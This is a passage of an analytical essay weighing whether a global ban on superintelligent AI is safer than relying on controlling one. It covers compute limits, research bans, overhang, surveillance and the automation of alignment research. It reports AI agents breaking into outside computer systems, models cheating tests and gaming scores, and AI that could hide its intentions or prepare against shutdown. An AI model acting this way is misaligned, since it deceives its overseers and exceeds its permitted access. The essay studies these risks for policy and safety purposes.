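The transformer is evidence for both sides. Its inventors used eight older chips, and all the models they trained for their original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation could do that in under two hours. But most of the transformer's benefit appeared only when companies used it in far larger training runs. A ban might therefore fail to prevent the next such discovery while still preventing most people from benefiting from it. However, a government with a large secret cluster could read about the discovery and use it at full scale.

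The evidence for a slowdown is also incomplete. Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models, and their largest figures are extrapolations. They did not test improvements in data or anything introduced after 2023, so they left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to an estimate they cite, switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would have, although these models cost much more to run. Someone who could not train a larger model might still improve an existing one by turning it into a reasoning model.

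### Whether governments can ban the research

Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some research as well as chips to hold AI back for more than a few months. In *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. But they estimate that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, and that police and intelligence agencies could then deal with the rest, as they would with people enriching uranium in a garage.

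The 99.9% figure is a guess, but a legal ban would remove most of the money. If 50,000 people have the skills, the remaining 0.1% would be fifty people. That is enough for a capable research group but far too few to replace an industry that spends billions a year. Public disapproval would also help, since many talented people would avoid a field their friends considered reckless.

The comparison with uranium is of limited help because authorities generally leave the basic science alone, though they would presumably act against somebody building a working plant. Physicists have openly studied how to separate uranium isotopes with lasers since the 1970s, even though a cheap method would make nuclear weapons easier to build. Similarly, work on statistics, chip design or neuroscience could lead to better AI algorithms without anyone intending it. An AI ban would miss some of this work unless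 it covered all of these fields, which would block a lot of useful research.

A research ban would be harder to enforce against states than against individuals. Barnett points out that governments may refuse to let inspectors see classified research programmes, and that researchers may move to countries that do not cooperate. Even a government without such a programme would struggle to prove that it had none. A ban would therefore probably do more to stop companies from publishing steady improvements than to stop a determined state from making a few of its own.

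Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because once a method is public, anyone can keep a copy. A research ban can slow the rise in the hazard, but it can't lower the hazard to what it would have been if the ban had started earlier.

### Models that people have already released

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If a company publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary hard drive. Training such a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few.

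Like DeepSeek-V3, some of these models were trained with more compute than the draft would now allow. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. They consider current models safe enough to keep using. The danger is that someone could apply better methods to the old weights without repeating the original training. Sixteen H100s could reach the draft's limit on further training of such models in about six months.

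Each release therefore makes a later ban less secure. If a ban's annual risk of failure was growing by 20% a year, and one release doubled that risk in every year, the ban would reach a 50% chance of having failed about four years sooner. Several such releases could bring failure forward by more years than good inspectors could delay it.

A dangerous model would still be a problem if its developer kept it private, because developers make many copies during training and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Barnett concludes that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained, because controlling the use of an existing one would mean monitoring even small clusters. This is a strong argument for starting a ban before such models exist, but it is little help if one already does.

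### Whether permitted AI would do the research

A ban on people doing AI research would lose much of its effect if AI systems could do the research instead. Tadepalli models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which AI can do. For research to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people, AI has to take over more of the tasks and do them with less compute. This happened in 49% of simulations based on recent trends, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of a real acceleration. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, which a ban would restrict.

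A ban could stop AI from taking over more tasks by freezing the capability of permitted models. Under Tadepalli's equations, those models could then increase research output only up to a limit, however many copies people run, because humans still have to do the remaining tasks. If AI can do a share *a* of the tasks, it can multiply output by at most (1 − *a*)^(−2.56), using the central estimate of how easily some tasks can substitute for others.

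A model able to do half of the tasks could therefore speed up research by at most about 6×, and one able to do 90% could speed it up by at most about 370×. If doing more of one task could not make up for doing less of another, the maximum speedups would be 2× and 10×. If a ban had reduced human research to a tenth of its former level, a sixfold speedup would bring total research back to about 60% of its former level, and a tenfold speedup would cancel the reduction.

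The timing of a ban therefore matters a great deal. If governments acted while AI could do only a small part of the research, and restricted both chips and research, efficiency could plausibly improve by around 1.3× a year. If they waited until permitted or downloadable models could do most of the research, efficiency might keep improving by 3× a year or more, and even a well-enforced ban might last only a few decades.

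## Whether a failed ban is as bad as failed control

Suppose a ban on ASI and control of an ASI each have a 1% chance of failing every year. The symmetry objection is then right that each will probably fail within a century, but that does not make them equally dangerous. If control fails, people face an ASI they cannot control. A failed ban means that somebody builds an ASI or becomes free to build one, and people may still manage to control it.

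### Catastrophe after a ban takes two failures

A safeguard with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 39.5% chance of failing within 50 years (1 − 0.99^50). If every failure of control is a catastrophe, control carries a 39.5% risk of catastrophe over that period. A failed ban leads to catastrophe only if control then fails. If that happens after 60% of failed bans, a ban carries a risk of about 24% (39.5% × 60%).

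Both inputs are guesses, so the table shows several values for each. The last three columns give the overall risk of catastrophe if 30%, 60% or 90% of failed bans lead to catastrophe.

| Ban's yearly hazard | Chance it fails within 50 years | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 7% | 13% | 20% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| 2% | 64% | 19% | 38% | 57% |

Only the last figure is higher than the 39.5% risk from control with a 1% hazard. With the 60% figure, the two risks are equal when the ban's hazard is 2.1%. If the hazards are the same, the ban can't be riskier than control over the same period, because even if every failed ban ended in catastrophe, its risk would only equal control's 39.5%.

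The advantage shrinks over longer periods if control has to be perpetual. Suppose that once the ban fails, people have a 1% chance each year of losing control of the ASI. The chance that both safeguards fail is then 9% within 50 years and 26% within 100 years, compared with 63% within 100 years for control alone. Both probabilities approach 100% as the period lengthens. Anyone who accepts Yampolskiy's argument should therefore expect the ban to delay the catastrophe, by a century on average in this example, but not to prevent it.

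Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) use the same reasoning in *AI Survival Stories*. Their "Swiss cheese" model is named after a model of accidents in which each layer of protection has holes. The layers are a scientific barrier to powerful AI, a ban, alignment and oversight, and humanity survives if any one of them holds. They warn that humanity's chance of survival depends on whether the holes are independent, so they estimate each layer's chance of success assuming the earlier layers have already failed.

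That assumption matters because the conditions that break a ban may also make control harder. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cooperative or hostile. In a cooperative world, a ban has a 10% chance of failing and control a 20% chance. In a hostile world, the chances are 70% and 80%. The chance that both fail is then 29%. Multiplying their average failure rates, 40% for the ban and 50% for control, gives only 20%. That is too low because most failures of the ban happen in the hostile world, where control usually fails too.

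The chance that control fails is in dispute. *AI Survival Stories* argues that powerful AI systems would come into conflict with people over scarce resources and over who is in charge. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replies that the paper does not show that this conflict would be destructive. If Svarc is right, a failed ban is less dangerous than the table suggests, but so is an ASI built without any ban, and the case for a ban is weaker.

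### Reckless builders and overhang

The 60% figure may be too low after a failed ban. People who doubt the danger are the most likely to break a ban, so the first ASI might come from an unusually careless builder. A secret project can't ask outside experts to check its work, and its leaders may skip safety tests because they fear being inspected or bombed before they finish. If 90% of failed bans ended in catastrophe, a ban with a 1% annual chance of failing would carry a 36% risk of catastrophe over 50 years and lose most of its advantage over control.

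Carlsmith suggests that governments adjust their safety standards if unapproved projects are catching up. For example, if intelligence agencies reported that a reckless project was a year from finishing, governments could start a supervised project of their own, even though its safety methods were imperfect. The ban would have failed, but the reckless project would not necessarily finish first.

A ban could also make control harder afterwards by creating an overhang, a buildup of unused hardware and know-how that allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the ban ends. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, thinks AI might improve almost overnight after a pause because developers could suddenly use all their chips for training. He expects a longer pause to produce a larger jump.

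A rough calculation shows how large the overhang might be. If computing per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each improved by 1.3× a year during a ten-year ban, the same money would buy about 190 times (1.3^20) as much effective training at the end. Before the ban, training compute grew about fivefold a year and algorithms improved about threefold, or 15× a year combined, so the overhang would equal about two years of progress at the old pace. If algorithms kept improving by 3× a year during the ban, it would equal about five years.

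Even then, AI would be less advanced than if development had continued for all ten years. The danger of an overhang is that progress happens too quickly. Developers might skip several generations of models, and people would lose the chance to find problems in one generation before the next arrived.

The jump would probably be largest if the ban collapsed openly, because companies could immediately train new models in the data centres they had been using to run permitted ones. A secret builder would have better algorithms but only the chips it had hidden. Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting chip production during the ban or lifting it in stages. Carlsmith thinks imagining a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged is misleading. He prefers restraints that continue to apply at each new level of capability.

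### Failures that people can repair

Governments can repair many breaches of a ban before anyone finishes an ASI, so a comparison between a ban and control should use how often violators succeed rather than how often they try.

People can also recover from some failures of control. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, define an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. A disaster near that threshold would leave nearly everyone alive and able to respond. A fair comparison counts only irreversible failures on both sides. A loss of control is irreversible if the AI can stop people from regaining control, and a breach of a ban is irreversible only if it produces such an AI.

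In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and people contained those incidents. So a failure to control today's AI need not be final. The incidents are much weaker evidence about ASI, which could foresee attempts to shut it down and prepare for them. The incidents also support Yampolskiy's premise that no safeguard is perfect, since both companies knew of the danger and had tried to prevent it.

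Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give a reason to think recovery will get harder as AI becomes more powerful. They compare the damage to ripples in a pond. Anyone can make ripples by throwing a rock, but cancelling them takes very precise movements, and larger ripples are harder to cancel. Some harm, such as a death, cannot be undone.

Losing control of an ASI would not necessarily mean extinction. *AI Survival Stories* considers futures in which AI systems rule the Earth but set aside a kind of wildlife refuge for people, and others in which they leave for space. But these possibilities don't favour control over a ban. If only half of uncontrolled ASIs would be catastrophic, that halves both the risk from failed control and the risk from a failed ban followed by failed control.

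A ban is also easier to repair because the people trying to break it are no cleverer than the people enforcing it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne point out that even if safety and danger grow equally fast on average, danger will sometimes be ahead. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both getting stronger, when Luthor needs to be ahead only once. An inspection agency will have bad months too, but a violator who needs a year to build an ASI has to evade inspectors all year, whereas an ASI might need only a few minutes without supervision. A ban loses this advantage if violators can build an ASI within weeks.

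### Whether delay makes the eventual failure worse

The main argument of *AI Safety* is that measures which only delay a failure can make it worse. It begins with a climber who is certain to fall eventually. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident.

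The version for AI has four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures can be expected to make AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not take these safety measures. The argument does not apply to safety measures in general, because sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion. They add that taking it seriously could lead to a ban on some kinds of AI research.

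Cappelen and colleagues think safety is unlikely to improve faster than danger grows and so prevent the failure, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety gets harder with each improvement. Similarly, hitting a bullseye that takes up a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. Both points also apply to a ban, which relies on fallible inspectors and has to stop every project that could succeed.

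A commenter on a forum post of Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's paper objects that it overlooks the main safety measure people are asking for, which is stopping AI development. A ban is more like persuading the climber to stay where she is than giving her chalk. If she stays four feet up, a later fall is no worse than an earlier one.

The argument could still apply to a ban with a large overhang. The ban might prevent an early failure, involving a moderately capable AI, that would have frightened governments into acting. The first serious failure might then come twenty years later, when a group with much better methods goes straight to ASI.

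Even so, the conclusion depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose that without a ban, the first serious AI failure is certain to happen within 50 years and has a 50% chance of ending humanity. Suppose that a ban lowers the chance of such a failure in that time to 40%, but raises the chance that the failure would end humanity to 80%. The ban then reduces the overall risk from 50% to 32%. If the ban were certain to fail, it would raise the risk to 80%.

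The argument is therefore a problem for someone who wants a permanent ban, thinks it will eventually fail, and expects the overhang to keep growing. It is less of a problem for a conditional ban, which is meant to end before it fails. It also has little force if the first ASI would kill everyone no matter when somebody built it, since a later one could hardly do more harm. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a maximum amount of damage, their argument applies only up to that point. But they suggest there may be no maximum, because an AI could torture people indefinitely instead of killing them.

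Uncertainty about when a failure will happen can raise the average damage, even if the average wait stays the same. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure after exactly twenty years does 400 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely after ten or thirty years, the average wait is still twenty years, but the average damage is (100 + 900) / 2 = 500 units. A ban makes the date very uncertain, which counts against it if damage really does keep growing this way.

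A ban might also prevent the small accidents that persuade people to support it. *AI Survival Stories* considers accidents one of the likelier routes to a ban, if they are large enough, clearly caused by AI, and hard to blame on a fault that engineers could fix. Under a successful ban, such accidents would be rare, and a generation that had never seen one might think the ban unnecessary. This would make the ban more likely to fail over time, but it's a poor reason to let AI get more dangerous now, because nobody can be sure that the first accident will be small.

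### Surveillance and concentrated power

A successful ban could also do harm. Matthew Barnett thinks that maintaining one for more than a few decades would probably require a world government with a global police force. He argues that a country that broke the ban might become richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Governments have failed to abolish tax havens, where the temptation is much smaller. Some countries might refuse to join the ban, and forcing them could mean war.

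He also expects advanced AI to become too cheap for ordinary law enforcement to control. Based on one estimate of the human brain's computing power, people might eventually train a human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. That AI might run on consumer devices, since a brain uses only 12 watts. To stop people from reaching that point, governments would have to suppress research that a few people can do on ordinary computers and share online, including much of what we now consider free speech.

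Barnett illustrates what this could involve by quoting Bostrom's description of a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. Computers would analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. Bostrom imagined it as a safeguard against any cheap technology that could destroy civilisation, not AI specifically.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, makes a similar case with rough probabilities. She thinks an attempt at a global pause would probably fail, but that a successful one would carry a 30% to 40% chance of tyranny. She puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1% to 2%. On those figures a ban is clearly a mistake, because it could reduce the risk of catastrophe by at most one or two percentage points.

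For someone who thinks AI is more dangerous, the decision is closer. In the example at the start of this section, a ban has a 60.5% chance of lasting 50 years and reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe over that period from 39.5% to about 24%. If permanent tyranny is as bad as an AI catastrophe and happens only when the ban lasts, the ban is worthwhile as long as the chance that a lasting ban leads to tyranny is below about 26%. Belrose's figure is above this limit, so it would count against the ban even at this much higher risk from AI. If tyranny is only half as bad as an AI catastrophe, the limit rises to 52%, and her figure is well below it.

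The limit would be higher if AI without a ban might also lead to tyranny. Carlsmith points out that unrestrained AI development could give a few companies or governments enormous power, and that a slower pace might allow time to prepare checks on that power. Barnett agrees there is a decent argument that AI makes totalitarianism easier, but thinks building a totalitarian state to prevent one would be self-defeating.

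Supporters of a ban reply that governments have held back other technologies without becoming police states. The United States, for example, has nearly stopped building nuclear power stations. Many countries forbid human cloning, and China arrested a researcher who edited the genes of human embryos that were later born. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented much of the research on deliberate intervention in the climate, known as geoengineering. Innovation depends on experts, money and a favourable legal system, so a ban in a few leading countries can hold back a whole field.

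Like the weapons treaties, these restrictions are weak evidence about the next few centuries, and AI research is harder to contain because people can do it remotely. But a police state might not last for centuries either. Any long-lived institution has to persuade the next generation to maintain it, and people may support an ordinary law more willingly than one that requires constant surveillance.

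How intrusive a ban has to be depends mainly on how much computing power an ASI would take. As long as it takes 100,000 chips, governments can focus on large data centres and chip factories. If 100 are enough, they have to check universities and small businesses, and if one is enough, they have to watch people's homes. Progress in algorithms and hardware reduces the number of chips needed, so Barnett's worst case belongs to the later years of a long ban. Slowing that progress would postpone it, but policing algorithms could require intrusive surveillance much earlier. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithmic research much more frightening than inspections of data centres.

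Governments might also let a ban fail rather than accept that much surveillance. A commenter on Barnett's essay thinks global totalitarianism is extremely unlikely because almost all people and states would prefer AI development to it. Barnett answers that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. Both could be right, because a government that watches its own citizens closely might still refuse to let a foreign agency watch them.

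If the commenter is right, a ban would be less oppressive but more likely to fail. The risk of tyranny therefore partly falls as the risk of failure rises. A critic overestimates the total risk by assuming that governments will tolerate cheating when arguing that a ban would fail, but watch everybody when arguing that it would lead to tyranny. Belrose avoids this mistake because she thinks a ban would probably fail and fears tyranny only if it succeeds.

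Concentrated power could be a problem even without mass surveillance. A national regulator can approve a technology without owning it, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft it doesn't build. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard to do internationally. To get approval for a new model, American developers might have to show their methods to an agency with Chinese staff, and American officials would expect those methods to reach the Chinese government. Rival countries might then have to merge their work into one project, or one country might have to become strong enough to impose rules on the rest.

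This problem comes mostly from permitting new AI, not from forbidding it. A complete halt gives inspectors a lot of power but gives nobody an ASI. When governments lift the ban, they have to decide who may build the first one. The globally monitored project envisaged in MIRI's draft treaty would then control the most powerful technology in the world. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and giving the rules an expiry date. An expiry date would make permanent tyranny less likely, but it would also give every member a regular chance to end the ban too early.

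He also warns that restraint could make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian countries, for instance if only the democracies obeyed the rules or if everyone had to share technical secrets. An authoritarian government might then use AI to gain permanent military dominance. A global ban avoids much of this danger while it is effective, but a ban that democracies observe and others secretly break increases it.

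### A halt that nobody lifts

People might also keep a ban long after it stopped being useful. Barnett notes that scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA (combining genetic material from different organisms), but that other temporary measures have lasted. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear power stations. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty five years later.

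A halt on AI might be especially hard to end. Barnett doubts that developers could prove their systems safe within decades if this were required, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. A growing overhang would make ending the ban look more dangerous each year, so cautious governments might keep extending it. After several centuries, people might see technological stasis as natural and desirable. Barnett does not find a permanent halt particularly plausible. In 2023 he gave a 10% to 50% chance to milder legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

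A permanent halt would deprive all later generations of the benefits of a safe ASI, which might include cures for ageing and much greater wealth. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also thinks people won't have that option, because restraint will be too imperfect to last.

The fear of a permanent halt is hard to reconcile with the symmetry objection. A ban with a constant 1% annual risk of failure has about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years, so anyone who thinks bans inevitably fail has little reason to worry about permanent stagnation. If surveillance reduced the annual risk to 0.01%, the ban would have a 97% chance of lasting that long. Permanent stagnation is therefore mainly a danger of the kind of ban that Barnett expects would require a police state.

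People can reverse a ban, but not human extinction. This is an important advantage, but only if citizens keep the power to repeal the ban. Barnett uses East Germany to show that the effects of an oppressive government can outlast it, because people there still vote differently from those in the west decades after reunification. But East Germany also shows that people can get rid of a police state. A world government would be harder to remove, because people would have no free neighbouring countries to compare it with and its opponents would have nowhere to go.

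Barnett agrees that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence that one was imminent was strong enough. He pointed out that GPT-4 seemed to understand and follow most human moral norms, and thought most advanced AIs might turn out more ethical than most people. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence against this, though they do not show that an ASI would try to kill anyone. Anyone who shares his optimism should reject even a fairly mild ban. People who think an uncontrolled ASI is likely could accept considerable surveillance for a few decades, but they would still have good reason to refuse a ban that citizens could never repeal.

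## What the time gained has to be used for

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, but they do not expect it to last indefinitely. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No" and add that "some other off-ramp will be needed". They expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI, or that someone would get around the ban. They also think a permanent halt would be a bad choice even if it were possible, because it would probably require draconian control over what people think and do, and because they want later generations to be free to explore the stars.

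They therefore accept the symmetry objection's conclusion that a permanent ban would eventually fail. They still want a ban because they think people could use the time it gains to prepare for ASI, so their case depends on what people can achieve before the ban fails.

### If safe ASI is possible, and if it is not

How long a ban has to last depends on whether people can learn to build a safe ASI. If Yampolskiy is right that they cannot, no amount of research will end the danger, and the symmetry objection applies fully to the ban.

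Suppose a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, and researchers have a 2% chance each year of discovering how to build a safe ASI. A solution is then twice as likely as a failure in any given year, so the chance that the solution comes first is about two-thirds. If r is the yearly chance of a solution and b is the ban's hazard, and both are small and constant, the chance is roughly

r / (r + b)

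With r at 0.2%, it falls to one in six. If safe ASI is impossible, r is zero, and the ban is certain to fail before anyone finds a solution.

Nobody knows whether safe ASI is possible. If there is a 30% chance that it is impossible, the two-thirds in the example falls to just under a half. A long, unsuccessful search would also be evidence that it is impossible. By Bayes' rule, fifty years without a solution would raise the 30% to 54%. People who had supported the ban as a temporary measure might then end up defending it indefinitely.

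Even if safe ASI is possible, people might not be able to recognise a safe design. Governments would then never have good grounds for lifting the ban, which would be almost as bad as safe ASI being impossible. Each use of the time gained therefore has to reduce the danger in a way that people can check.

The proposed uses need very different amounts of time. The times in the table are illustrative guesses. The last three columns give the chance that a ban lasts long enough if its yearly risk of failure is 1%, 2% or 7%. The 2% and 7% figures are close to the rates at which earlier weapons treaties failed to stop countries from acquiring the weapons.

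| Use of the time | Years needed | 1% | 2% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research mostly by AI systems | 5 | 95% | 90% | 70% |
| Better institutions | 15 | 86% | 74% | 34% |
| Alignment research by people | 30 | 74% | 55% | 11% |
| Enhancing human intelligence, then research | 40 | 67% | 45% | 5% |

### Alignment research by people

A ban would most obviously give human researchers time to work out how to give an AI the goals they intend. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve this before they build ASI. Nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. Because experts disagree about how hard alignment is, Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if the work went well. Carlsmith also expects human researchers to need a very long time if the problem is hard, because there are few of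 them and they work slowly.

It would be difficult to know when they had succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that scientists often misjudge evidence. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, for which there was no good evidence. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because people could keep testing their ideas safely. A mistaken theory of alignment might be discovered only after somebody had used it to build an ASI.

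Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, measurements of what happens inside a model, and experiments on weaker systems. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about an ASI. Bowkis and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. A ban gives people more time to find mistakes, but it also keeps them from building the stronger models on which a method might fail.

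### Alignment research by AI systems

AI systems might do the work much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and answering disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

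For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of work on average.

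That comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike the people, the agents could revise their methods after seeing each score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

A ban would need existing AI to help make stronger AI safe, and a further experiment was closer to this. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

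These results show that AI can quickly reduce faults that people already know how to measure. They are much weaker evidence about ASI, which might have faults that do not appear in today's models. Chen and colleagues warn that agents cannot work on a fault that nobody has a test for. Some faults may appear only when an AI works independently for days. Each experiment on them would take much longer, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. They did not try hard to avoid detection, and agents that did might be harder to catch.

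Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could mislead people even if the AI systems were not trying to sabotage it. Developers train these systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that people overlook. The systems may also make mistakes no human would make, or give arguments no human can follow. Current models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

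Many studies can also share one mistaken assumption. Suppose an AI initially has a 50% chance of secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the AI is safe. If the studies are independent, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and amount to one study, the chance falls only to 33%. AIs doing this research would be especially likely to share assumptions if they were built from the same model, and they could write far more papers than anyone could check.

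Small risks could also accumulate. Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps to establish that the next one is safe. If each of these handovers had a 2% chance of a serious, undetected mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten handovers would be about 18%. The argument against perpetual control is the same, except that the risk accumulates over years instead of generations.

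Scher and colleagues call reliance on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble. The first AIs able to do it may not be capable enough to solve the hardest problems quickly, and building more capable ones would be dangerous. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly make such AI researchers both safe and useful, and considers this a better bet than a plan that takes decades. The August results support his view that AI could save a lot of time, at least on measurable faults. But it would still be hard to know whether an ASI is safe, and saving time is of little use if the answer is wrong.

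### Enhancing human intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent. They think today's scientists depend too much on trial and error for a problem that people have to solve on the first attempt. They want researchers clever enough never to predict that an engineering project will finish on time and within budget unless it will. They hope such people could get from human intelligence to superintelligence safely.

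Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the biological methods and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the alignment research. If the method worked only on embryos, the first researchers would need twenty years or more to grow up and train. The ban would have to hold through decades of improving algorithms. If its risk of failure rose over that time, its chances would be worse than those in the table.

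Whole brain emulation, which means copying human brains into computers, could shorten the wait because the copies could run quickly and in large numbers. Carlsmith thinks the technology is far away, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so putting much more effort into it might make a big difference. AI could also speed up the research, though biological experiments would still take time. A ban would also have to leave enough computing power to run the copies.

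Testing whether enhancement had made people better at forecasting or mathematics would be fairly easy, but knowing whether to trust them would be harder. Carlsmith notes that the usual reasons to expect an AI to seek power also apply to people, and that enhanced people might not share everyone else's values. Some might help to break the ban, and they might outwit ordinary inspectors.

### Institutions, public consent and delay for its own sake

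Governments could also use the time to prepare for ASI politically. Carlsmith mentions improving how people form beliefs, coordinate and make decisions, and strengthening the ban itself. Better institutions could make a reckless project less likely and help governments agree on who may build the first ASI, though they would not make its goals safer. Political preparation is also the only use of the time that directly lowers the ban's hazard while it is in force.

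Some of this progress would be easy to measure. For example, governments could hide a few chips as an exercise and see whether inspectors found them. Other improvements might disappear after an election, whereas a sound alignment method would still work under a new government.

Polls could measure public consent, but the answers may depend heavily on the questions. According to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*, about 64% of Americans polled by FLI thought nobody should build superintelligence until it could be proven safe or controllable, and 5% favoured rapid, unregulated development. FLI campaigns for a prohibition, and Americans are a small part of the world's population, so these figures show at most that one country would not consent yet. People could also consent to a superintelligence that turned out to be dangerous.

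Delay might be worthwhile even if nobody learned anything. If an ASI would kill everyone whenever somebody built it, postponing it for thirty years would give people thirty more years of life and allow another generation to be born. If Yampolskiy is right, this is the only benefit of a ban, and nobody needs a theory of alignment to confirm it. But the delay itself would not make ASI less dangerous when somebody eventually built it. If a safe ASI is possible, people would also wait longer for its benefits.

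### How safety research can weaken a ban

Research that makes AI safer can also make it easier to build. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that studying today's language models might help people design AI deliberately instead of growing it through training. But they expect that, long before anyone fully understood these models, people would understand enough to build much more efficient AI but not enough to align it. Faster algorithmic progress would make the ban more likely to fail in any given year, so the research might shorten the time available to complete it.

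Carlsmith wants restrictions that leave room for safety research, including research by AI systems. He doubts that governments could keep up a halt for decades, and a short halt is of limited use if nobody is allowed to do safety research during it. He also points out that enhanced humans would probably have to study real AI systems eventually, so enhancing people first would postpone the conflict between a ban and this research without resolving it.

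The formula r / (r + b) shows when each side would be right. Suppose that without research on AI systems, the yearly chance of a solution is 0.5% and the ban's hazard is 1%. The chance that a solution comes first is then one in three. If allowing the research raises the yearly chance of a solution to 3% and the hazard to 2%, the chance that a solution comes first rises to 60%. If the hazard rises to 6% instead, that chance is one in three again. Allowing the research is therefore worthwhile if it multiplies the yearly chance of a solution by more than it multiplies the hazard. Nobody has measured either effect, and they probably differ between kinds of research, since a test for deception is less useful to someone building ASI than a new training method is.

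MIRI's draft treaty would not stop all research of this kind. Monitoring would begin at 10^22 FLOP. Half an hour of training on one chip takes about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation, so 1,601 such runs would use about a tenth of that threshold, not counting the computing needed to run the agents themselves. Above the threshold, however, inspectors would allow only approved training methods and would treat new ones as evidence of forbidden research. Someone who wanted to try a promising new alignment method on a larger model could therefore look like a violator.

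Governments could license alignment laboratories, but any results the laboratories shared might leak to secret projects. If the laboratories kept their results secret, fewer people could check them for mistakes.

### Conditions for ending a ban

An exit condition is a stated test that must be met before governments lift a ban. The MIRI draft and the October 2025 statement set different exit conditions.

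| | MIRI draft | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of safety | Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years and agree that their methods work | Scientists broadly agree that people will build superintelligence safely and controllably |
| Public support | Not listed | Strong support |
| Other dangers | Strong controls on misuse and proliferation; leaders may add conditions on unemployment or concentrated power | Not listed |
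| Next step | A cautious project under global monitoring | Not stated |

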